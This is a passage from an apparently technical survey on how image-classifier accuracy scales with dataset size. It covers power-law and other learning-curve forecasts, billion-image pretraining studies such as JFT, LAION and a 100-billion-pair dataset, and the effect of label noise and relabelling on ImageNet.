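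The formula that predicts accuracy best can also give the worst estimate of how many images to collect. Fitted on 10% of ImageNet, the arctangent predicted accuracy with by far the smallest error. But it flattens so early that a team relying on it would have collected 4.5 million images to reach 67% accuracy, five times the number needed. The other three formulas usually underestimated the number of images. A team that relied on the power law and could collect data only once would have ended up with as little as 43% of the images it needed, depending on the target accuracy.

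The remedy was to collect images in stages. After each of up to five rounds, the simulated team retrained the model and refitted the curve. With the power law, the team ended up with at least 85% of the images it needed for every target on ImageNet. Lucas and colleagues also added a safety margin by aiming slightly above the target, and they tuned the size of the margin on CIFAR-10. With both measures, collection guided by the power law always reached the target on ImageNet. The simulations interpolated between models that had already been trained, and they assumed that new images would be of the same kind as the old ones.

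Another way to handle uncertain forecasts is to predict a range. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single best curve with a probability distribution over plausible curves. The distribution centres on a power law or an arctangent and widens as the forecast moves away from the data. It also includes assumptions, partly from medical experts, about the highest accuracy the task allows.

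The researchers tested the method on medical images, including chest X-rays, ultrasound pictures and brain scans. They trained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fitted the curves to results from 60 to 360 images. They measured performance by AUROC, the percentage chance that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When predicting results for up to twice as much data, the power-law version was off by 0.1 to 2.2 points. For up to 20,000 images, more than 50 times the data, it was off by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The arctangent version was sometimes better, but it was off by 13.5 points on one chest X-ray task. An ordinary power law without the probabilities had similar errors to the probabilistic one, so the method's advantage is the range it gives around each prediction.

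Those ranges were only partly reliable. A 95% range should contain the true result 95 times in 100. At 20,000 images, the power-law ranges contained it every time on six of the seven tasks the team checked in detail, so they were wider than necessary. On the seventh, detecting fluid around the lungs, they contained it 100% of the time at 5,000 images, 94% at 10,000 and 49% at 20,000, so their reliability at 5,000 images did not predict their failure at 20,000.

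These forecasts look better than those for ImageNet over a longer distance, but the task was easier because the team trained only one layer of a pretrained network.

Yang and colleagues extended the power law to this kind of transfer in 2025. Their formula adds separate terms for the number of pretraining images, the model size and the number of fine-tuning images to an irreducible error, so more pretraining images cannot remove the error that comes from having few fine-tuning images. They varied both datasets from 5% to 100% of full size and found that pretraining data had the largest influence on the final error, followed by model size. They fitted the law to the sizes they measured, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for other sizes.

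### Reasons to doubt the law

Viering and Loog conclude that the power law is only a good candidate for the shape of deep networks' learning curves. They point out that early studies mostly judged the shape by looking at a chart. Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with any other formula or report how well it fitted. Viering and Loog are also sceptical of a Google team's claim that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of images, because a logarithm grows without limit, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

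This objection is serious because the forecasts by Lucas and colleagues depend so much on the choice of formula. It applies less to Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose formula correctly predicted results that they had not used to fit it. But other formulas might have predicted those results as well, so this success does not show that the power law is the best one.

Other formulas fit better than a power law in some settings. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, some simple formula fitted the curve well in 86 cases. Of these, an exponential, which falls much faster than a power law, fitted best in 64, and the power law fitted best in 13. That study tested only how well each formula fitted the points already measured. The most extensive comparison that Viering and Loog cite found that power laws often fit well, but several other formulas with four adjustable parameters do about equally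 well.

Even when the power law is the right shape, the exponent is hard to estimate. Viering and Loog cite a study that allowed for irreducible error and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for error rates, larger than those of Hestness and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that a change in the exponent can be offset by a change in the irreducible error. A flattening curve could have a small exponent and no irreducible error, or a larger exponent and more irreducible error, and the two give very different forecasts. *How much data do you need?* (Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj, 2024) describes earlier work on vision and language which found that the exponent that best fits the measured points can differ considerably from the one that extrapolates best.

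The curve also depends on tuning. Hestness and colleagues saw a clean power law only after adjusting the model size, and often the training settings, at each dataset size. Without this, the error drifted above the power-law line on large datasets. They took this as a sign that the network needed more tuning, and for word prediction extra tuning did bring the error back to the line or just above it. Tuning further is useful advice for engineers, but it makes the law hard to refute, because one can always blame a poor result on the settings. A forecast from the curve holds only if someone does the tuning at the larger size.

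A curve can flatten before the model reaches the irreducible error. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, split CIFAR-10 in two, trained a "teacher" network on one half, used it to label the other half, and trained "student" networks of various sizes on those labels. The labels had no noise, and the larger students were big enough to copy the teacher exactly, so the irreducible error was zero. The students' error still levelled off as he added images. A plateau on ImageNet could likewise come from the way networks learn rather than from wrong labels or ambiguous photographs.

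More training data can sometimes increase a model's error. In one well-studied pattern, the error falls, peaks when the number of training examples roughly matches the number of input features or parameters, and then falls again. In deep networks, this is called sample-wise double descent. In simple linear models, well-chosen regularisation, which penalises extreme weights, can remove the peak. In another pattern, called dipping, more data makes the model permanently worse. This can happen when the model cannot represent the right answer and training minimises something other than the measured error. Most classifiers train on such a substitute because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. Viering and Loog's clearest examples of dipping come from simple models on small constructed problems, so it is probably not a major worry for large networks on ImageNet.

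The power law also treats all images as interchangeable. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 subsets of 5,000 to 45,000 images, with 30 different mixes of the ten classes at each size. Accuracy varied among training sets of the same size, and it varied more when the sets were small. They therefore replaced n with a weighted sum of the number of images in each class, so an image from a difficult class can count for more than one from an easy class. Curves like those of Hestness and colleagues apply when researchers add images at random, and choosing the images carefully can give a steeper curve.

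## Do the gains continue with hundreds of millions or billions of images?

A learning curve measured on ImageNet-1k alone stops at 1.28 million images. To go beyond that, researchers vary the size of the pretraining dataset, which measures something slightly different. The extra images usually have rougher labels and different classes, so a million of them may not improve performance as much as another million ImageNet images would.

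In these studies, the number of different images in the dataset is easy to confuse with the number of images seen, which counts an image again each time the model trains on it. Ten passes over 300 million images count as three billion images seen.

### Google's 300 million images

Graphics cards and networks improved every year from AlexNet to 2017, but the standard pretraining dataset did not grow. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of using a dataset more than 200 times larger, JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About a fifth of the labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories are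 also very uneven, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

The team pretrained a 101-layer ResNet for four passes over the data, which took two months on 50 graphics cards. They then fine-tuned it on several benchmarks and compared it with the same network trained on ImageNet alone, which they also fine-tuned where the benchmark was a different task.

| Task | ImageNet only | Pretrained on JFT-300M |
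|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (top-1 accuracy) | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Object detection, COCO (mAP) | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Object detection, PASCAL VOC (mAP) | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (overlap score) | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Locating people's joints, COCO (average precision) | 62.4 | 64.8 |

COCO contains everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. Its detection score also depends on how tightly each box fits the object, so scores are much lower than on PASCAL. In segmentation, the model labels every pixel, and the score measures how well its regions overlap the true ones. Performance improved on every task, and leaving out test images with near-duplicates in JFT-300M made no significant difference.

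The ImageNet error fell from 22.5% to 20.8%, a cut of about 8%, which is small for so many images. Based on the exponent of 0.309 from Hestness and colleagues, the cut would have been more than 80% if the new images had been as useful as extra ImageNet photographs. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network at every dataset size, while the 101-layer ResNet stayed the same. Sun and colleagues also based their training settings on experience with a million images, and they think their results therefore understate the value of the data.

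On COCO detection, the larger network gained more from the extra images. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet added 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs found that detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suspect that its older, smaller networks could not make use of the data, and that its labels were noisier.

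The number of classes mattered little, as Huh and colleagues had found within ImageNet. With 30 million JFT images, a network trained on the 941 labels that match ImageNet classes scored 31.2 on COCO detection, and one trained on all 18,291 labels scored 31.9.

### Can four points tell a logarithm from a power law?

Sun and colleagues repeated the pretraining on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They concluded that detection and segmentation scores rise with the logarithm of the number of images, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Viering and Loog doubted this claim.

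The detection scores provide a check on how much the four points show. On a held-out part of COCO, the score was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. The table below compares three curves that pass through both results. One is a logarithm, and the other two are power laws for the distance to a maximum score. That maximum is 100 in one and 50 in the other, in case wrong or ambiguous annotations make higher scores impossible.

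| Pretraining images | Logarithm | Power law, limit 100 | Power law, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| 30 million | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 100 million | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| 300 million | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| 300 billion | 51.5 | 49.5 | 44.9 |

Between 10 and 300 million images, the logarithmic and power-law curves never differ by more than 0.6 points. Sun and colleagues called scores of 31.2 and 31.9 on par in their test of the number of classes, so they treated a gap of 0.7 as too small to matter. The four data points therefore cannot distinguish a logarithm from a power law. They show that gains continued up to 300 million images without an obvious plateau, but they are weak evidence about what happens at 300 billion.

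The curve also mixes the effect of more images with the effect of more training. The team used each model after four passes over its subset, so the model with 300 million images had trained ten times as long as the one with 30 million. On the full dataset, longer training alone raised the detection score from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four.

Pretraining on about a million images that people had checked gave a better result than pretraining on 30 million that an algorithm had labelled. A network pretrained on the checked images, the ordinary ImageNet training set, scored 34.5 on the same test, while one pretrained on the 30 million JFT images scored 31.9. Both networks had seen between 100 and 200 million images in total, counting repeats. Settings designed for ImageNet may have helped the first network.

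### Three billion images and much larger models

The next larger datasets were Instagram photographs labelled with hashtags, which were used to pretrain convolutional networks. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google (2021) then varied the dataset, the model and the length of training together. They used JFT-3B, a successor to JFT-300M with nearly three billion images and noisy labels from about 30,000 classes, to train vision transformers with about 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters.

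They summarised the results in a double-saturating power law, a power law that flattens at both ends:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

E is the error on ImageNet. The other terms are:

- C is the compute spent on pretraining, which they measured in days of work by one core of a Google TPU chip.
- a and b set the height and steepness of the curve, as before.
- c is the irreducible error. They needed it because their largest models did worse than a pure power law would predict.
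- d corrects the curve for very small models. Without it, the formula would give an infinite error at zero compute, but even a model that always guesses the same class is right some of the time.

Unlike the formula in the previous section, this one does not contain the number of images. It describes the best result for each amount of compute, when the researcher also picks a suitable model and enough data. Too little data shows up as a model that stops improving and drifts away from the curve. The effect is visible in the top-1 accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet, for models that had each seen about 16 billion images in pretraining:

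| Model | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 77.5 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| S/16 | 22 million | 83.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| B/16 | 86 million | 84.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| L/16 | 303 million | 85.6 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The smallest model gained nothing from a hundred times more data. B/16 gained almost two points up to 300 million images and then stopped improving, while L/16 still gained half a point between 1 and 3 billion. Zhai and colleagues conclude that large models benefit from data beyond a billion images. The results point that way, but the evidence for a gain from 1 to 3 billion is thin. When L/16 had seen half as many images in training, it scored 87.9 with both the 1 and 3 billion image datasets, and the tables give results for the two largest models only at 3 billion.

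Extra pretraining images helped much more when few labelled ImageNet images were available afterwards. Zhai and colleagues also froze each pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on ten labelled images per class. In this test, L/16 scored 67.2% after pretraining on 30 million images and 81.5% after pretraining on 3 billion. The gap was 14 points, but only 3 when the model could train on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. A large labelled dataset seems to make up for much of the shortfall in pretraining data. Studies that fine-tune on all of ImageNet may therefore understate how much billions of pretraining images help someone with a few thousand labels.

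In the ten-image test, the large model L/16 also overfit when it had too little data. Trained on 30 million images, it reached its best score of 72.2% after about 55 passes through them (1.6 billion images seen), then got worse as training continued. Ti/16 didn't get worse, because it was too small to overfit.

Some of JFT-3B's advantage over JFT-300M does not come from its size. Models trained on JFT-3B led those trained on JFT-300M by about one point on ImageNet before either had seen 300 million images. No model had seen an image twice at that stage, so the lead must come from other differences between the datasets.

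Zhai and colleagues' largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time. With ten labelled images per class it reached 84.86%, higher than the top-5 accuracy AlexNet reached with more than 100 times as many labels. Larger models also needed fewer images to reach a given accuracy. Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to match its accuracy with ten labelled images per class, and about 20 times as many to match it after fine-tuning.

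### Billions of captioned images

Google did not release JFT, and a labelled dataset has a fixed list of classes. Image-text models avoid both limits by learning from captions that people have written on the web. The model learns to match each image in a large batch with its own caption, a method called contrastive learning. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private collection of 400 million pairs.

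Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, 2022) repeated the method with public data from LAION, a non-profit group that assembles datasets from a web archive. They trained models of different sizes on datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs, and varied the number of pairs seen during training from 3 to 34 billion, counting repeats. Their best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 78.0%, from a large model trained on all 2.3 billion pairs.

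They fitted power laws to the best error at each level of compute, for their own models and for OpenAI's. They did this for ImageNet and for two retrieval tests, in which the model has to find the right picture for a caption:

| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Retrieval, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 |

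Since the model designs were the same and the training methods close, Cherti and colleagues attributed the differences to the data. OpenAI's selection may have favoured pictures like those in ImageNet, while LAION used a CLIP model to discard pairs whose caption did not match the picture, which may help with retrieval. With an exponent of 0.16, halving the ImageNet error takes about 76 times as much compute, and with an exponent of 0.11 it takes more than 500 times. The OpenAI exponent comes from only three models, so it could easily be inaccurate.

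The same model design reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and 75.2% when trained on LAION's 2.3 billion. LAION's dataset had nearly six times as many images but gave no advantage, because they were selected differently.

Whether more images help also depends on how long the model trains. When two of the smaller models saw 3 or 13 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, they did no better with a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs than with one of 400 million, and sometimes did worse. When they saw 34 billion, the larger dataset was clearly better. A bigger model, L/14, needed the larger dataset to benefit from longer training. With 400 million pairs, its retrieval scores barely improved between 13 and 34 billion pairs seen. Comparing dataset sizes at one fixed training length can therefore hide a gain from more data.

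### One hundred billion

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving every model the same total training. The Google DeepMind team collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times the largest dataset previously reported, and filtered out little except harmful images and personal information. They then trained each model on a total of 100 billion pairs, using 100 passes over a random 1% of the dataset, ten passes over a random 10%, or one pass over all of it.

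The errors of their largest model, in per cent, were:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Recognising landmarks around the world | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Recognising bird species, ten examples each | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Telling where a household photograph was taken | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

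Increasing the training data from 1 to 10 billion pairs cut the error on ImageNet by 14%, and increasing it from 10 to 100 billion cut it by 3%. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from the second increase across their standard tests, which mostly reflect life in Western countries, but they did find a significant gain on tests of cultural diversity. On household photographs, each increase cut the error by about 9%, which fits a power law with no visible floor.

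Image-text models can do better than 75% on ImageNet. Cherti and colleagues got 78.0% from 2.3 billion pairs, a small fraction of the data Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues give several reasons for their lower score. They trained on captions in many languages, while the LAION subset was in English, they skipped half of the text and image pieces in each example to save compute, and they left the data almost unfiltered. Under their fixed training recipe, adding more of this data beyond 10 billion pairs improved ImageNet accuracy very little.

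### Why rare things need so many images

Web crawls contain far more pictures of common things than of rare ones. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects accuracy. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including all the ImageNet classes, and estimated how often each appears in five pretraining datasets of 3 to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

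Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of it. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds about as many points as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the later step takes a hundred times as many new images. Udandarao and colleagues argue that "zero-shot" is a misleading name, since the models do well mainly on concepts that appear many times in their training data.

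These results compare different concepts within a dataset, so common concepts could simply be easier to recognise. They are also more likely to have pretraining images that closely resemble the test images. To test this second possibility, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Overall scores dropped sharply, but the relation with frequency remained. It also held for a model trained on synthetic images and captions. The finding is therefore fairly robust, though these checks don't fully separate rarity from difficulty.

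This plausibly explains the pattern that Wang and colleagues found. ImageNet consists largely of things that are common on the web, so a crawl of 10 billion pairs already contains plenty of examples of most classes. Rare things need a much larger crawl to reach that point. In the 100 billion pairs, only 0.001% of the text is in Māori, or about a million pairs. The 1-billion sample would have had about 10,000. Collecting more web data at random is therefore an inefficient way to teach a model about rare things, because nearly all of the new images show common ones. Making JFT-300M ten times larger with the same mixture would add about 1,200 images of train conductors and 18 million of flowers.

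A different crawl would not help much either. Udandarao and colleagues found that the five datasets had very similar proportions of common and rare concepts, despite being collected and filtered differently.

### Training without labels or captions

Self-supervised learning needs neither labels nor captions. In one common form, the model receives several altered views of the same picture, such as different crops, and learns to represent them similarly. Researchers had mostly trained such models on ImageNet or on collections chosen to resemble it. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images from a dataset made for image-text training, without the captions.

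To test the models on ImageNet, Fan and colleagues froze them and trained only a new last layer on the labelled images. When each model had seen every web image once, accuracy rose steadily from 84.7% at 1 billion parameters to 86.0% at 7 billion. When they attached the models to a language model that answered questions about pictures, the average score rose from 49.0 at 1 billion parameters to 52.8 at 5 billion. Models of the same sizes trained only on ImageNet-1k stayed at about 46, so the extra parameters helped only with more varied images.

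The team then trained the largest model for longer. Since the dataset had only 2 billion images, it was now seeing them again:

| Images seen | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Segmentation (overlap score) | Reading text in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 86.0 | 49.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 billion | 86.3 | 47.4 | 30.0 |
| 8 billion | 86.5 | 42.1 | 36.4 |

The model got slightly better at ImageNet, much better at reading text and clearly worse at segmentation. The ImageNet results alone would suggest that extra training has a small benefit and does no harm. The gains were probably larger for reading text than on ImageNet because web images are full of signs, labels and diagrams, which ImageNet hardly tests. The study doesn't show whether 8 billion different images would have prevented the decline in segmentation.

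Self-supervised models also improved more with size than models trained on the same images with captions. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the self-supervised models' average question-answering score rose from 49.0 to 53.9, while the captioned models' score rose from 52.3 to 53.0. But more data did not always beat better-matched data. An earlier Meta model with about a billion parameters reached 86.0% on ImageNet after training on 142 million images selected to resemble the standard benchmarks. It used larger versions of the test images, so the comparison is rough.

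### Will the images run out?

Training sets grew from 1.28 million images in 2012 to 100 billion in 2025, a factor of about 78,000, or a little over 16 doublings. The largest collections are private. Wang and colleagues describe LAION's 5 billion image-text pairs as the largest public dataset, and they did not release their own. They note that Common Crawl, the public web archive from which LAION took its images, contains more than 250 billion pages. This is only a rough guide to the number of different images available, because a page can hold many pictures or none, and the same picture can appear on many pages.

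The supply of web images is unlikely to be the main limit on a test like ImageNet, because models can train on the same image many times before they stop improving. Cherti and colleagues' L/14 model kept learning up to about 30 passes over 400 million pairs, and Zhai and colleagues' L/16 did best in the ten-image test after about 27 passes over 300 million images. At 30 passes, a dataset of 100 billion images would allow training on 3 trillion images, counting repeats, which is 30 times as many as Wang and colleagues gave their models. Larger models may stop improving after fewer passes, but even then the cost of training would probably become a limit before the number of images did.

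The outlook is worse for rare subjects. If the next tenfold increase cut errors by the same proportions as the last one, a trillion pairs would lower Wang and colleagues' error by about 0.7 points on ImageNet and about 5 points on household photographs. Getting 100 million pairs in Māori from an ordinary crawl would take 10 trillion pairs in total, 40 times the number of pages in Common Crawl.

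## How much does noise in the training labels hurt?

Nobody checks the labels of hundreds of millions of web images by hand, and about a fifth of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

During training, each example nudges the network's weights to raise the probability of its label. Suppose a few hundred out of a thousand cat photographs have labels picked at random. The nudges from the wrong labels go in many directions and largely cancel, while the nudges towards "cat" add up. The right label only needs to be more common than any single wrong one, even if most labels are wrong. In a dataset with ten classes and ten randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, about 18% of the labels are right, and each wrong class gets about 9%.

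Systematic labelling errors do not cancel out. If a labelling algorithm marks most photographs of tortoise-shell glasses as "tortoise", the errors all push the network toward the same wrong prediction, and training on more of these photographs only strengthens that prediction.

### Memorising wrong labels

Averaging works only if the network learns what many examples have in common, but a large network can instead memorise each label. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on images with random labels. On CIFAR-10, several kinds of network fitted all or nearly all of these labels, but their accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet-1k, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.1% of new images correctly. With the true labels and the same settings, it fitted 99.5%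 of the training images and classified 59.8% of new ones correctly. High accuracy on the training images therefore doesn't show that their labels are good.

The team also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Memorised errors can reappear on new images in the same proportion as in training. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) merged the CIFAR-10 classes into "animal" and "object", then relabelled 30% of the cats as "object". A network that fitted every training label misclassified about 30% of the cats in the test set and few other animals. If it had predicted the most common label for cats, it would have classified them all as animals.

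Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks with different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave different answers on new ones, with growing confidence. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too. Networks that memorise random labels therefore don't learn a common rule, and their answers on new images depend on their starting weights. Averaging several networks' predictions might reduce the damage from random errors, although Attri and Guth did not test this.

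Memorising also takes longer than learning a real pattern. According to the curves Attri and Guth fitted, their networks reach 95% accuracy on the 50,000 training images after about 12 passes with true labels and about 36 with random ones. A network that sees each image only a few times should therefore memorise few wrong labels.

### How many wrong labels can a network tolerate?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correctly labelled examples in three datasets and added randomly labelled ones. Even with the most noise they tried, their best networks did far better than chance:

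| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet-1k | 5 | over 70% (top-5) |

The ImageNet result is less impressive than it sounds. A single AlexNet, an older and weaker design than the ResNet in this test, reached about 82% top-5 accuracy with the original labels. The training set also still contained every correct label, because the noisy examples were repeats of the same photographs with random labels. On MNIST, using new images instead of repeats made no difference, but the team did not report this check for ImageNet.

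The number of correct labels a network needed rose slightly faster than the ratio of random to correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of examples rose about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000.

The averaging argument predicts roughly this increase. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one shrinks the right label's lead over each wrong one by a factor of about 4.6. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 4.6², or 21, times as many examples. By the same rule, if a share p of the labels is random, a dataset is about as useful as a clean one (1 − p)² times its size.

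Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, provide data to check this rule on photographs. They trained a network similar to AlexNet on small versions of the ImageNet-1k images, either replacing some labels with random wrong ones or removing some images:

| Training set | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million images, original labels | 47.1 |
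| 1.2 million, 5% of labels wrong | 45.8 |
| 1.2 million, 15% wrong | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million, 32% wrong | 40.1 |
| 800,000 images, original labels | 43.8 |
| 600,000, original labels | 42.5 |
| 400,000, original labels | 39.3 |

Making 15% of the labels wrong reduced accuracy about as much as removing a third of the images, compared with 28% under the rule. Making 32% wrong was equivalent to removing about 60%, compared with 54% under the rule. The rule therefore slightly underestimates the damage, perhaps because the network memorised some of the wrong labels. With 32% wrong, the network had about 816,000 correct labels but did clearly worse than one trained on 800,000 images alone. Deleting the mislabelled images would have been better than keeping them.

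Real errors are rarely spread evenly over all classes. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this on MNIST by making some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. The uneven errors did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The team also found that adding randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. This is encouraging for web data, which contains many irrelevant pictures.

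### Hashtags as labels

The largest test of noisy labels in this period used photographs from Instagram. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook (2018) pretrained convolutional networks to predict the hashtags that users had attached to up to 3.5 billion public images. They used WordNet to merge hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, but did little else to clean the data. Users often add hashtags unrelated to what is visible and omit others that would fit.

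The best network reached 85.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time. Networks of the same family trained on ImageNet alone levelled off at just under 80%, however large they were. The record network was pretrained on 940 million images with about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match the ImageNet classes, not on the full 3.5 billion images with 17,000 hashtags. When the team froze a smaller network and trained only a new last layer, pretraining on the full set gave 83.6% accuracy and pretraining on the matched set gave 83.3%.

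To measure the effect of noise, the team replaced some of the hashtags on a billion images with others drawn at random, in proportion to how common each was. They then trained a new last layer on the ImageNet labels. The loss of accuracy grew much faster than the share of random hashtags. Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, report that replacing half of them lowered accuracy by 7.3% to 14.3%, depending on the number of classes in the target task.

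Mahajan and colleagues attribute the robustness to underfitting, meaning that their networks were too small to fit a billion images closely. Their training schedule also amounted to only about two passes over the images, which left little opportunity to memorise individual hashtags.

The test has two limits. The original hashtags already contained an unknown amount of noise, so it measured only the effect of adding more. The added errors were also random, while users' own mistakes often follow patterns.

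The choice of images and hashtags mattered more than moderate noise. Showing images with rare hashtags more often during training raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, more than twice the drop from replacing a quarter of the hashtags. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, networks pretrained on 17,000 hashtags were about 7 points more accurate than those pretrained on the 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet-1k.

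### Correcting the ImageNet training labels

Several groups have tried to remove or correct the wrong labels in ImageNet's training set. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, looked for images with doubtful labels by splitting the training set into ten parts. They trained a strong model on nine parts, used it to predict the labels of the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They then removed every image whose label disagreed with the prediction, about 10% of the total, and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. Its top-1 accuracy was:

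| Length of training | All images | Doubtful images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 270 epochs | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| 900 epochs | 75.9 | 77.4 |

Removing a tenth of the images helped every time, and it helped most in the longest training, as one would expect if networks memorise wrong labels late in training. Beyer and colleagues also changed the training objective so that a model could assign several labels to one image. With both changes and 900 epochs, accuracy reached 78.5%. An earlier automatic method for finding label errors, from *Confident Learning* (2019), gave a similar gain. Removing up to 10% of the training images with this method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5%, according to *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021).

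Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, replaced the labels instead of removing images. They point out that even a correct label can become wrong during training, because the network usually sees a random crop. A crop of a photograph labelled "ox" may show only the barn behind the ox. They estimate that 8% of crops do not overlap the labelled object.

Correcting the training labels by hand would be impractically slow. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier project in which five experts took more than three months to label every class in 2,000 images. At that pace, the experts would need about 160 years to label the training set.

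The team therefore used a strong classifier to predict the classes at each position in a 15-by-15 grid over every image. During training, each crop received the labels predicted for its own area. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 78.1% to 80.7% for a ResNet-101. They also tested which part of the new labels helped the ResNet-50:

| Labels used in training | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
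|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.5 |
| Machine label, one per image | 77.5 |
| Machine labels, several per image | 78.5 |
| Machine label, one per crop | 78.4 |
| Machine labels, several per crop | 78.9 |

Replacing each original label with a single machine-generated label gained nothing. The gain came from adding information about which objects an image contains and where they are. Removing the images on Beyer and colleagues' list of doubtful images gained 0.6 points in the same test.

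The classifier that made the labels had trained on JFT-300M, so some of the gain may come from those 300 million extra images and not from better labels. The classifier's quality also mattered, since the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1% with labels from a weak one.

Yun and colleagues also compared better labels with more images. A ResNet-50 trained with the new labels and stronger data augmentation reached 80.2%. Adding four million images from the full ImageNet collection, labelled in the same way, made the training set about four times as large and raised accuracy to 81.2%. This one-point gain was somewhat smaller than the 1.4 points from relabelling.

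Human annotators have still not relabelled the whole training set. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated only the validation images in 2026. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes fully annotating the training images as challenging and points instead to methods that infer an image's missing labels from its existing label.

### When do more images make up for wrong labels?

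More images can make up for random label errors if the number of correct labels grows fast enough. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) tested this by gradually replacing the clean CIFAR-10 training images with up to ten times as many noisy images from the web. Accuracy improved when the extra images added enough correct labels to outweigh the noise.

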